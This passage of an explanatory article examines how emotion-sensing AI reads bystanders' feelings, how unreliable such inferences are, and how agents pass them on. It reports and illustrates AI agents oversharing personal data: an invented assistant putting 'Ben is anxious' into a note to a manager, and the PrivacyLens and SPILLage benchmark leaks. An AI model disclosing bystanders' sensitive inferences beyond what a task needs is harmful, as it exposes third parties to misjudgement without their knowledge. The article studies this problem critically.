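# Emotion-sensing AI and the people around its users: how bystanders' emotional data is collected and passed on

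## What is emotion-sensing AI, and who are its bystanders?

Emotion-sensing AI is software that estimates how a person feels from signals such as face, voice, pulse, breathing and posture. Those signals and the estimates drawn from them are called affective data. In ordinary usage, a system that makes such estimates is an emotion recognition system, though the EU's AI Act defines that term more narrowly.

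The user is the person who wears, carries or operates the system, and on whose behalf it acts. A bystander is anyone else whose signals the system picks up without their agreement, such as a friend sitting across the table from someone in smart glasses, or a passenger in a car with a camera pointed at the driver. A recipient is anyone or anything that receives the result. This is often just the user, but it can also be a manager, the company behind the device or another program.

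### Where the field came from

These systems come from the research field of affective computing, which Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, defined in 1995 as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Most engineers then saw emotion as the opposite of clear reasoning. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls that a journal rejected her first paper on the subject, and that one reviewer called the content better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group after the idea in August 1995, and published a book, also titled *Affective Computing*, in 1997. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden, dates the term to the book, as many later accounts do.

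Picard's essay opens with Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, motion and temperature. One evening Jodie learned that her talk would start half an hour late, and she began to pace. A friend told her that pacing was not helping, so she stopped. She told him that evening that she thought it did help, but this made no difference. The recording later showed that her skin conductance, a sensitive measure of arousal (how activated a person is), had fallen while she paced. When Jodie showed her friend the curve, he promised not to interfere again. Picard concludes that objective information about emotion "carries much more power than self-reported subjective feelings".

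That power helped Jodie, who wore the sensor and decided who saw the curve. A bystander does neither, and a reading that others trust over a person's own word can just as easily be used against them.

Recognising emotion is a fairly modest part of affective computing, as Prégent points out; more ambitious branches try to make machines simulate or have feelings. The first commercial recognition systems analysed faces, relying on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that each basic emotion has its own universal facial pattern. Later reviews of the evidence did not support this theory. Amazon and Microsoft both launched face-based services in 2016. Newer systems combine the face with the voice, body movement and physiological signals such as heartbeat.

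### What the products do, and whose feelings they read

Today's products differ most clearly in whose feelings they are designed to read. At one end are devices that read only their user and so barely involve bystanders. TechSpot describes one example, the Sense glasses from Emteq Labs, which have sensors that map the movements of the wearer's facial skin and a camera that points down at the wearer's food.

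Recording pendants and bracelets are harder to classify. The Friend pendant listens constantly, recognises the wearer's tone and mood, and sends encouraging messages unprompted, according to *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026). *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that its maker relaunched it in July 2026 with a built-in voice and a new subscription for memory. By November, an Apple Watch or Amazon's Bee bracelet could capture all of a wearer's conversations, according to *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Recording a conversation is not the same as judging anyone's mood, but the audio includes other people's speech, and other software can analyse it.

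Large companies have at least considered that next step. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) describes a patent, published on 2 July, for a device that would pick up sighs, laughter and vocal tone and build a lasting log of the user's mood. Meta's spokesperson said that the company often files patents for concepts it may never implement, so the filing is evidence only of interest. Amazon did sell a similar device, the 2020 Halo Band, which analysed the wearer's tone of voice. After a public backlash, Amazon removed the microphone from the next model, and it ended the line in 2023.

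Other products are designed specifically to read bystanders' emotions. HapWare's *ALEYE Preorders are Here* offers a wristband that works with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses and recognises other people's "sentiments" (happy, sad, confused), expressions, gestures and body language. The company promised the first 1,000 units for late 2026. The Gadgeteer's *A Tiny Wearable That Reads the Room and Forgets It* reported on Scople, a small wearable camera that analyses the emotional reactions of the people its wearer talks to. The startup Moxiebyte showed it at a trade fair in 2026.

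The idea is older than either product and began as a way to help autistic children. IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions* describes the Superpower Glass system, which sent video of family members to an app on a caregiver's smartphone. The app identified the family members' expressions, and the child wearing the glasses saw the result as an emoji or a written word.

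The hardware for this third kind of product is already common. Meta has sold seven million pairs of smart glasses, by The Next Web's count. Manufacturers now aim to make smart glasses indistinguishable from ordinary ones, according to *Smart glasses*, a 2026 compendium in which CNIL, the French data protection authority, gathered the positions of its G7 counterparts.

Organisations operate emotion-sensing systems too, usually without anyone wearing anything. Prégent's survey of the market covers most of the familiar kinds:

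- **Car cabins:** some systems can stop a person from driving who appears too tired, stressed or drowsy.
- **Shops:** some retailers analyse customers' emotions. In Japan, Aeon supermarkets use a system called Mr. Smile to rate the length and sincerity of employees' smiles.
- **Call centres:** SoftBank has planned software that makes angry callers sound calmer to the operator.
- **Voice assistants:** Alexa and Siri were among the first chatbots with basic emotion recognition.
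- **Social robots:** from 2010 the European ALIZ-E project developed robots to keep young patients company in a Milan hospital, and one of its technical goals was to analyse emotion.

In these settings the "user" is a company or institution, and the person in front of the camera may be its customer, patient or employee.

### An invented example: Ana and Ben

In this invented example, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, have lunch together. Ana is wearing glasses with an AI assistant. The assistant estimates Ben's pulse at 104 beats a minute, notes that his voice sounds tight, and stores the sentence "Ben is anxious". Days later, it includes that sentence in a handover note to their manager.

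Ana is the user, Ben is the bystander and the manager is a recipient. None of the makers above advertises a product that does all of this, though several of the steps exist separately. ALEYE labels other people's moods. Omi, another always-listening wearable in Forristal's round-up, stores context about its user, writes to-do lists and helps schedule meetings.

The stored sentence about Ben depends on four different things, though it looks like a single fact. Product descriptions and news stories often don't distinguish between the four.

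The first is the raw signal, which here is video of Ben's skin and a recording of his voice. Neither is data about feelings until software processes it.

The assistant uses the signal to estimate a bodily state, in this case that Ben's pulse is 104. A doctor could check this estimate by taking his pulse.

"Anxious" is the inferred emotion, and nobody can check it in the same way. A man's pulse could also be 104 because he has just run up the stairs, drunk two coffees or heard good news. Jodie's wristband showed that her skin conductance peaked during her talk and stayed high afterwards while she dealt with faulty audio-visual equipment. The curve alone does not show whether she was frightened, thrilled or just busy.

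The last part is identity, the word "Ben". The assistant might get his name from face recognition, a calendar entry or Ana saying it aloud. Identification is a separate capability, and companies are working on it separately. In June, *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses could soon recognise who you're looking at* (Cross, 2026) reported that Meta's glasses might soon tell wearers the name of the person in front of them. 404 Media found a Meta patent for glasses that detect who is in the frame and compile highlights of events such as a dinner party.

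Keeping the four apart matters because a safeguard for one may do nothing for the others. A shop camera can count frowns without identifying anyone. Ana's assistant could delete every second of video and still keep "Ben is anxious". Scople is a real example. Its maker stresses that it stores no footage, has no microphone and keeps everything on the device. Yet its sales page invites buyers to ask how many people they met today and to search past days by person or scene. For that search to work, some record of those people has to remain, even if the footage is gone.

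### Kinds of bystander

Ben knows Ana and can see her glasses, but many bystanders have less information. Their relation to the user largely determines what they can know, how much power they have and whether they can refuse. The table gives a rough picture, and individual cases will differ.

| Bystander | Knowledge of the device | Power relative to the user | Chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
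| Conversation partner | Only if the user mentions it or the device is easy to spot | Often about equal | Can ask the user to switch it off, at some social cost |
| Household member | Usually good | Varies; one person may control the device and the account | Poor, because avoiding it means avoiding home |
| Colleague | Patchy | Equal between peers, low if the employer is the user | Weak, especially if the employer supplies the device |
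| Customer or caller | A sign or a recorded notice, if that | Low | Can go elsewhere, if there is an elsewhere |
| Stranger | Almost none | No relationship to draw on | Practically none |
| Child | May see the device without understanding it | Lowest | Depends on an adult |

Knowing about an emotion-sensing device does not always give bystanders a chance to refuse it. A teenager whose parents keep an emotion-sensing speaker in the kitchen may know exactly what it does and still be unable to avoid it. A stranger on a train could change seats, but has no reason to without knowing the device is there. CNIL's compendium says that it can be "practically impossible" to get consent from people in the background of a recording, and that people who do not know a device captured them will not ask anyone to delete the data.

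Colleagues can also be bystanders, and it matters a great deal whether the user is a peer or their employer. The Irish Times (2026) noted that Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings. Everyone in such a meeting may be a bystander, and the person who receives the data may decide whether they are promoted.

People's roles can also change. With Superpower Glass, the child is the user and the software labels the parents' faces. Ben belongs in two rows of the table because he sat down as Ana's lunch companion, but the remark about him reached their manager as information about an employee. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, centers on that shift from one setting to another.

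### Why an agent is different from a sensor

If Ana's glasses had only shown "pulse 104" in the corner of her view without storing it, Ben might still have objected, and with reason. But Ana would have seen the number while looking at Ben, when she could also see that the stairs or the coffee might explain it, and the number would have been gone after lunch. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user without an instruction for every step, changes this in two ways. First, it stores the reading, so something that was at best true for a few minutes becomes a lasting description. The note describes Ben as an anxious person and leaves out the pulse, the date and the uncertainty. Second, the agent writes and sends messages, so the description can reach people who weren't at the lunch, at a time neither Ana nor Ben chose. Ana may not even notice the line in a long handover note, and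 the manager can't tell whether it came from her own judgment or from an estimate of Ben's heart rate. Ben could have laughed it off over lunch, but now he doesn't know there is anything to respond to.

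## What can a system tell about the feelings of someone who is not its user?

The line "Ben is anxious" in the handover note was based on a pulse of 104 and a tight voice. Software can measure both without touching Ben, and does so quite well if he sits still in good light a few feet away. Inferring from these measurements that he is anxious is much harder. It is hardest with people the system has never recorded before, which includes most bystanders.

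### Pulse from ordinary video

Every heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels under the skin, and blood absorbs light. A face therefore darkens and lightens very slightly with each beat, far too little for anyone to see. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers the pulse from those changes in ordinary video. Methods differ in detail, but they generally follow the same steps:

1. The software finds the face in each frame and selects an area of skin, preferably one that no beard or spectacles cover.
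2. It averages the colour of that area, which gives one red, one green and one blue value per frame. The noise in a single pixel is much larger than the pulse, but averaging 10,000 pixels shrinks random noise about a hundredfold. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second yields 300 values for each colour. Green is usually the most useful because, as *Chaos in Motion* (2024) explains, oxygen-carrying haemoglobin absorbs more green light than red.
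3. A band-pass filter removes everything too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. The filter in *Chaos in Motion* kept 0.7 to 2.5 hertz (cycles per second), which is 42 to 150 beats a minute.
4. The software calculates how strong each remaining frequency is and takes the strongest as the pulse. A peak at 1.2 hertz means 72 beats a minute, since 1.2 × 60 = 72. *Spectral Reflectance based Heart Rate Measurement from Facial Video* (2019) gives a real example, measured at the nose, with a peak at 1.21 hertz, or 72.6 beats a minute.

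The length of the recording limits how precisely software can measure a pulse. A window of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T hertz apart, so a ten-second window can separate pulse rates about 0.1 hertz, or 6 beats a minute, apart. Ben's pulse of 104 beats a minute falls between two of those steps, 102 and 108. Software can interpolate between them if the peak is clean, or it can use a longer window. A thirty-second window could separate rates about 2 beats a minute apart, but it would also blur any change in Ben's pulse during that time.

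It is hard to measure a person's pulse from video during lunch. People chew and nod roughly once or twice a second, which is within the frequency band that the filter keeps, and the camera on Ana's glasses moves whenever her head does. *A Reproducible Study on Remote Heart Rate Measurement* (2017) noted that the early webcam experiments needed a motionless person and proper lighting, and that the field had no standard way to evaluate its methods. *R2I-rPPG* (2024) added two filters, one that drops colour changes too large or too small to be a pulse and another that uses the optical properties of skin to separate the blood signal from movement.

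In *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, Protopopov (2025) wrote that researchers had tested recent methods in ideal conditions and that the methods were less accurate in realistic ones. Movement, light levels and make-up interfere. Protopopov's own method copes better with distortion, but it performs best on a camera with the infrared filter removed, and most consumer devices have that filter. Melanin also absorbs part of the light before it reaches the blood, so the pulse signal is weaker on darker skin and more easily lost in noise.

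The technique needs nothing except video, so any old recording with a steady enough face in it is a possible source. (Software can also strip the pulse out of a video before anyone analyses it.)

### Heartbeat and breathing by radio

Radar does not need light or a view of the face. A device sends out a radio wave, the wave bounces off the person's chest, and the device compares the returning wave with the one it sent. If the chest moves by a distance d, the round trip changes by 2d. The phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives, then shifts by

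φ = 4πd/λ

where λ is the wavelength. A 60-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 5 mm. If the chest moves 0.5 mm, the phase shifts by 4π × 0.1, or about 1.26 radians, a fifth of a full cycle. A receiver can detect that easily.

*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016) describes EQ-Radio, a system built at MIT that is the best-known attempt to infer emotions from such reflections. Its radio used wavelengths of roughly 4 to 5.5 cm, so the same half-millimetre movement shifted the phase only about a tenth as much. A bigger difficulty was that breathing moves the chest far more than the heartbeat does, so Zhao and colleagues analysed acceleration instead of distance. For a smooth back-and-forth movement, acceleration grows with the square of the frequency. If someone breathes once every four seconds (0.25 hertz) and has a pulse of 72 (1.2 hertz), this strengthens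 the heartbeat about 23 times relative to the breathing. Heart contractions are also jerkier than breaths, which makes the heartbeat stand out further.

The software then had to find where each beat starts and ends. It had no fixed pattern to look for, because the shape of a beat in the reflections depends on the person's body and posture. It roughly divided the signal into beats, averaged them into a template, used the template to improve the division, and repeated this until nothing changed, usually after about eight rounds.

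EQ-Radio measured the length of heartbeats very accurately. Across 30 people and more than 130,000 heartbeats, its average error was 3.2 milliseconds, and the average beat lasted 740 milliseconds. At 10 feet, or with the person's back to the device, the median error was still under 8 milliseconds. The system needed that precision because whatever emotional information heartbeats carry lies in small differences between one beat and the next. Zhao and colleagues calculated that errors of 40 to 50 milliseconds would have cut the system's accuracy at recognizing emotions to 44%. A normal video camera takes a frame about every 33 milliseconds, so an average pulse rate from Ana's glasses is a much poorer input than the one EQ-Radio used.

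Radar is worrying for bystanders because it gives them so little to notice. *A window into the soul* (Sedenberg, Wong and Chuang, 2017), a survey of remote body sensing, lists radio systems that measure heart rate from several feet away and possibly through walls. These systems have no lens to spot, and turning away does little to prevent the measurement. Walking does help, because EQ-Radio could filter out small movements such as laughing but not large ones.

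### Voices, faces and whole scenes

Software that analyses a voice usually cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second. It measures pitch and loudness in each slice, then tracks how they vary, how fast the person talks and where the pauses fall. It also measures the timbre of the voice, often with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a short list of numbers that describe the shape of the sound spectrum on a scale resembling human hearing. These coefficients are a standard tool, and *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) includes them among the methods of emotion recognition. A "tight" voice typically has a higher pitch and a harder timbre because the muscles around the larynx are tense. A classifier trained on labelled recordings then matches the pattern of these measurements to an emotion.

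Voices are better evidence of arousal than of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Furious people and delighted people both tend to talk fast, loud and high. In a canteen, the software also has to separate Ben's voice from everyone else's, and Ana's mouth is much closer to the microphone than his.

Face analysis traditionally starts from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that breaks expressions down into "action units", each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brow. Units 6 and 12 raise the cheeks and pull up the corners of the lips, and together they make the Duchenne smile, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. The catalogue describes movements, not feelings, so software first detects the movements and then uses a separate rule or model to assign an emotion. Many newer systems skip the catalogue and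 learn to assign emotion labels directly from images.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces and feelings in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They report that software detecting only facial movements, not emotions, agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Face software has surely improved since then, but the result shows how much the higher figure depended on good photography.

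Multimodal language models are general AI models that accept pictures and sound as well as text. Someone can give the model a few seconds of video and ask how the man in the blue shirt feels, and the model writes an answer, often with reasons. This is probably the easiest way for an assistant in a pair of glasses to judge emotions, because it needs no special emotion software. The model can also use context that a pulse detector lacks, such as Ben saying that he has just run up four flights of stairs. However, its explanation can be just as fluent when its answer is wrong.

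| Channel | Working distance | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse from video | A few feet, with skin in view | Movement, poor light, make-up, beards and glasses |
| Radar | Up to 10 feet in the EQ-Radio heartbeat tests | Walking and other large movements |
| Voice | Anywhere a microphone picks up clear speech, including a phone call | Background noise, people talking over each other, a cold |
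| Face | Anywhere a camera gets a sharp view, best from the front | Turned or covered faces, shadows |
| Multimodal language model | Depends on the camera and microphone that supply it | Missing sound or picture, uncommon emotions |

### Do faces show what people feel?

Everything so far concerns bodies and behaviour. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a scowl means anger.

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review article, describes famous fieldwork that forms part of the case for universal expressions. Researchers asked people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the emotions in these faces with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans also recognised those in posed American faces. Many psychologists took this as support for Ekman's theory that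 anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness are the six basic emotions.

But those faces were posed, and people may know what a sad face is supposed to look like without making one when they are sad. Barrett and colleagues therefore concentrated on the faces people make spontaneously. They asked whether an emotion reliably produces its expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

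In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the facial expression expected for an emotion appeared in an average of only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. A system that detected every such expression would still miss almost four in five episodes. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, so either one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

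Evidence on specificity was much scarcer because most studies did not report how often a face appeared without the emotion. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported feeling. People in different cultures can also read the same face differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

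Barrett and colleagues conclude that these faces are neither reliable nor specific enough to infer someone's emotional state from, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists much the same shortcomings. They think faces do carry meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation. Barrett's team used photographs of professional actors in a later study, and Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* quotes her as saying that a single facial configuration can express anger, happiness or something else, depending on the context.

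Other psychologists think this proves less than it seems to. Alan Cowen and his co-authors replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They agreed that the six traditional emotions capture only a fraction of what people feel and show, and argued that a test of six stereotyped faces is therefore not a test of what faces can reveal in general. People also show embarrassment, triumph, relief and many blends, using the voice and body as well as the face. The objection seems fair, because a better pattern may exist even if researchers looked for the wrong one and did not find it.

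The same camp later ran a much bigger test. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, who watched 2,185 short videos and reported what they felt. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of feeling. When the researchers averaged many people's expressions for each video, the results were good predictors of the average feelings people reported, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

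Predictions from one person's face were only "modestly accurate". Individual reactions varied so much that a single one captured 14.5% of the variance in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Conditions were favourable, since the participants knew about the camera, kept their whole face in view, and had been told to use their faces expressively. Some of the researchers also worked for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-recognition technology, so they had no obvious reason to play down what faces reveal.

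For a bystander, that finding matters more than which camp is right. An advertiser who shows a film to a thousand people may learn something about the audience from their faces. But Ana's glasses capture one person's face once, and the data from both camps suggest that this is weak evidence of what that person feels.

The theoretical debate continues. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports an objection from Barrett's side that one of the statistical methods used in Cowen's research tends to recover the emotion categories the researchers chose in advance. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) argues that the two camps are partly answering different questions. Basic emotion theories concentrate on how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory of constructed emotion concentrates on what causes an emotion in the moment. Both could be largely right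 about their own question, but that might not make it any easier to tell what Ben feels from his face.

### What a fast pulse can and cannot show

Hardly anyone can fake or suppress their pulse at will, as they can a facial expression, but a pulse carries less information than a face. A fast pulse is a sign of arousal, which is only one of the two scales. Zhao and colleagues sorted emotions into four categories by arousal and valence, and anger and joy are both in the high-arousal half. Someone who learns that Ben is "charged up" still doesn't know whether he is angry, joyful, or has just climbed the stairs.

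Researchers have looked hard for bodily patterns that would identify emotions more reliably. Barrett and colleagues summarise meta-analyses of hundreds of experiments on heart, breathing and sweat responses, which found no set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies one emotion and not another. In anger, for instance, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Single studies often report distinctive patterns, but the next study finds different ones, even with the same method and similar people. Barrett and colleagues allow that today's measurements may be too crude and that better ones might reveal clearer patterns.

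Combining signals should help somewhat. Sedenberg and colleagues suggest that if heart rate rises while another measure, such as skin conductance, stays flat, the cause may be mental. But a camera across the table cannot measure skin conductance. They describe body data as "precise yet ambiguous", which fits Ben's case: 104 looks exact, and that makes the label "anxious" seem exact too. They also note that people can usually confirm or dispute a photograph of themselves, but would struggle to do so with a record of their own body signals. Ben doesn't know what his pulse was at lunch, so he would have no basis for disputing the number if someone showed it to him.

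### Strangers have no baseline

A system can only recognise a change in someone's pulse, voice or face if it knows what is normal for that person. Resting pulses differ a lot between healthy adults. A reading of 104 is a big change for someone whose resting pulse is usually 60, but it might only be the effect of a second coffee if their usual pulse is 90. Voices and faces vary in the same way, and some people's normal expression looks stern.

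The 2016 EQ-Radio study shows how much accuracy can drop when a system has not been trained on the person it is sensing. Twelve people, half of them with acting experience, used memories, music, photos or videos to make themselves feel anger, sadness, joy or pleasure. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier separately for each person, it identified the right emotion 87% of the time. When they trained it on eleven people and tested it on the twelfth, accuracy fell to 72.3%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. A chest-worn heart monitor did hardly any better, at 73.2%, which suggests that the radio sensing was not what limited accuracy. Microsoft's face-based service reached only 39.5% in the same sessions, because the emotion often did not show on people's faces.

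The 72.3% figure is too high an estimate for strangers, because EQ-Radio subtracted each person's own neutral readings, taken on the same day, from the features it used. Zhao and colleagues did this because caffeine, sleep and general mood shift the signals from day to day, even within one person. Each person tested was therefore new to the classifier but had still sat for a calibration. The participants were also alone in the room, and the test used only the periods in which they reported feeling the emotion. A system sensing a stranger across a lunch table has no calibration and many more than four possibilities to choose from, including boredom, hunger and worry about the rent.

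Other wireless experiments had mixed results. *Deep learning framework for subject-independent emotion detection using wireless signals* (2020) reported 71.67% accuracy for people outside its training data, based on the heartbeat and breathing of 15 participants. *EmoSense* (2019) tested whether four emotions could be identified from the way physical expressions disturb a wireless signal. It reported about 85% accuracy for people in its training data and 40.86% for others. Body language may vary more from person to person than heartbeats do, but it is hard to be sure from studies this small.

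If Ana's glasses recorded Ben every day for a month, they could build up a baseline for him, and their guesses about his feelings would probably improve. The same is true of a smart speaker in a family kitchen. But a system gets better at reading bystanders only by keeping more data about them, so greater accuracy leaves them with less privacy. It would read relatives and colleagues best, and they have the least chance of avoiding it.

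### How current models score

Recent tests of multimodal language models cover far more material than the wireless experiments, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) describes a model trained specifically for emotion. The model reached 78.91% accuracy on the MER-UniBench benchmark, which is about four points above an earlier specialised model and near the top of the published range.

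General-purpose models do worse without extra training. In *EmoS* (2026), the Qwen-3 model chose the right label for 58% of the material, but a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 37%. Some of the models could not use the list of 28 emotions reliably and collapsed it to seven. Training on similar data raised Qwen-3 to 70%, with the biggest gains in uncommon emotions. For disgust, its F1 score (a combined measure of how many cases a system finds and how many of its labels are right) rose from 0.30 to 0.76. This matters for bystanders because the feelings that someone would most want to flag have the least data. Fear, like disgust and surprise, made up less than 6% of the examples.

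*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) is closer to everyday use of smart glasses, because it tested models with some of the cues missing, as they would be when a friend looks away or a passing tram drowns out a sentence. All seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and versions of Qwen3.5, scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, and the two smallest GPT-5 variants scored 26 and 27. The seven did not include the strongest systems of late 2026, and larger models would likely do better. But a wearable that has to answer quickly and cheaply may well run a small model.

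Nearly all such scores have a further problem. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, point out that the labels in most datasets record what annotators thought they saw, not what the person felt. Most systems also learned from actors who simulated emotions in front of a camera. A model with 79% accuracy may therefore agree with onlookers 79% of the time, and onlookers can be wrong about Ben too. Checking the model against Ben's own report would be better, since he ought to know what he feels. It would still be imperfect, because a person's own report is also a judgment, and some people find it hard to put feelings into words.

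Differences between groups add to the uncertainty, though the evidence here is more about people than about the newest models:

- Latif and colleagues found that the systems of 2022 did not perform well in multicultural settings.
- People in East Asia often recognise the standard Western faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Westerners do, according to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*. A broad smile that signals competence in the West may suggest naivety there.
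- Cowen and colleagues found that people in Japan used many of the same facial movements as Americans and Europeans for similar feelings, but with different intensity. A system that learned from one group what counts as a strong expression could easily misjudge the other.
- In *EmoSense*, accuracy for unfamiliar people was 43% for women and 39% for men, a small gap in a small study.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, however, found that 21 of 28 kinds of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it compared. This agreement suggests that better training data could reduce some of the cultural errors, but it doesn't prove that people feel what their faces are taken to mean.

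### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a detector worked much better on strangers than any of these results would justify expecting. It flags 80% of people who are distressed (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of people who are not (its specificity). An employer uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 50 are distressed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
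| Not distressed | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 230 people, and 40 of them are distressed. That is about 17%, so roughly five out of six alerts are wrong. The reason is that there are 19 times as many people who are fine as people who are not, and a fifth of that large group produces more alerts than four fifths of the small one. In general, the share of correct flags is

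(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

which here is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or 0.17. The base rate is the share of people who are distressed in the first place. In a laboratory test where half the clips show distress, the very same detector would be right in 80% of its alerts, and a company could truthfully print that number on the box.

Overall accuracy hides the problem too. The detector is right about 800 of the 1,000 people, while a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 950.

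Detecting more of the distressed people would hardly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Even with perfect sensitivity, the detector would flag 50 distressed people and 190 others, so 21% of its alerts would be correct. Raising specificity from 80% to 95% instead would bring that share to about 46%. However, most of the studies in Barrett and colleagues' review left out specificity.

An alert still provides some information, since it raises the chance that someone is distressed from 5% to 17%. That may be enough for a friend to ask "Are you all right?", which does little harm if the person is fine. But it is a poor basis for a message to a manager, because a wrong reading there can do real damage.

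All this assumes one reading per person, but a wearable assistant takes many. If the errors were independent, someone who is fine would have an 89% chance of at least one false alert in ten readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice, the errors would be concentrated among particular people, such as a man with a naturally fast pulse or a woman whose face looks severe at rest. Such a person would repeatedly get the same wrong label, and the repetition would look like confirmation to anyone who read the log.

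## How does a bystander's emotional data reach other people and companies?

A wrong label in Ana's log matters much more to Ben once someone other than Ana reads it. That can happen if her assistant includes the label in a message, a web search or a request to another program when the task doesn't require it. It can also happen when everything works as designed, because the glasses send video to their maker, and people who work there may look at it.

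### From the lunch table to the manager's inbox

*VisionClaw* (2026) describes an always-on agent that researchers have built for smart glasses. It connects what the camera sees to digital tasks, but it is not designed to read emotions. The table shows how Ben's data could travel along a similar route. The example is invented, including the percentages.

| Step | What the system has | What it gains | What it loses |
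|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Forty seconds of video and sound | A time and a place | Whatever happened off camera, such as Ben running up the stairs |
| Inference | Pulse 104, tight voice; anxious 55%, excited 25%, neither 20% | A label | What Ben was talking about |
| Memory | "Ben is anxious" | A name | The pulse, the percentages and the date |
| Retrieval | The same sentence, in a prompt about a handover | A link to work | The lunch |
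| Message | The same sentence, in a note to the manager | Ana's apparent authority | Any sign that software made the judgment |

When an assistant writes to its memory, it leaves out most of its uncertainty. A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations on its own, so the software typically has a model write and save a few short sentences that seem worth keeping. Suppose the assistant is 55% sure that the speaker is anxious and 95% sure that the speaker is Ben. If the two errors are independent, the chance that it got both right is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52%. The stored sentence would be worded the same way if that chance were 99%.

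When Ana asks for a handover note a few days later, the software searches its notes for relevant ones. A common method turns the request and each stored note into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · m) ÷ (|q| |m|)

Here q is the request, m is the note, and a score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. "Write a handover note for the project I share with Ben" will probably score high against anything that mentions Ben. The formula doesn't account for who will read the result. Unless the developer has added a separate check, only the model's judgment while it writes keeps the sentence about Ben out of the handover note.

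An assistant can also retrieve the wrong memory. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) used simulated emotional memories to identify replies that sound emotionally appropriate but draw on the wrong memory. In Ben's case, an assistant might attribute his tight voice to a deadline that nobody mentioned at lunch.

Ana could catch the sentence "Ben is anxious" before the note goes out, but she may not know where it came from, and she might think she once told the assistant herself. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this kind of problem. A human supervisor may see only an agent's final output and miss the earlier retrieval step or call to another program that mattered.

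The assistant can also pass on a bystander's emotional data without sending a message. If Ana asks for help with a team dinner, the assistant might search for "quiet restaurant for anxious colleague", which sends the label "anxious" to the search engine. It might also create a calendar entry called "Check on Ben (anxious)", which everyone with access to her calendar can read.

### What SPILLage found on live shopping sites

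Oversharing means passing on more information than a task needs, or passing it to more recipients than the situation allows. Two benchmarks from 2024, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, set the pattern for later tests of oversharing. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, summarize the benchmarks' main result as showing that models that stated privacy norms correctly still leaked information when they acted. In PrivacyLens, two strong models leaked information in about 26% and 39% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy. Those models are now well out of date, and the setting was simulated.

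*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI agents disclose unnecessary personal information on live websites. The researchers gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, with prompts that mixed necessary and unnecessary information. They did not attack the agents or tamper with the sites. In one task, a woman with type 2 diabetes wants affordable glucose test strips, and the prompt also mentions her divorce. The agent needs to know about the diabetes but has no reason to disclose the divorce.

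The researchers sorted disclosures by channel (typed content or behaviour such as clicks) and by directness (explicit or implicit). Their examples all concern the divorce:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Types "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Behaviour | Clicks a "Recently Divorced" filter | Scrolls through "Single Mom Party Supplies" |

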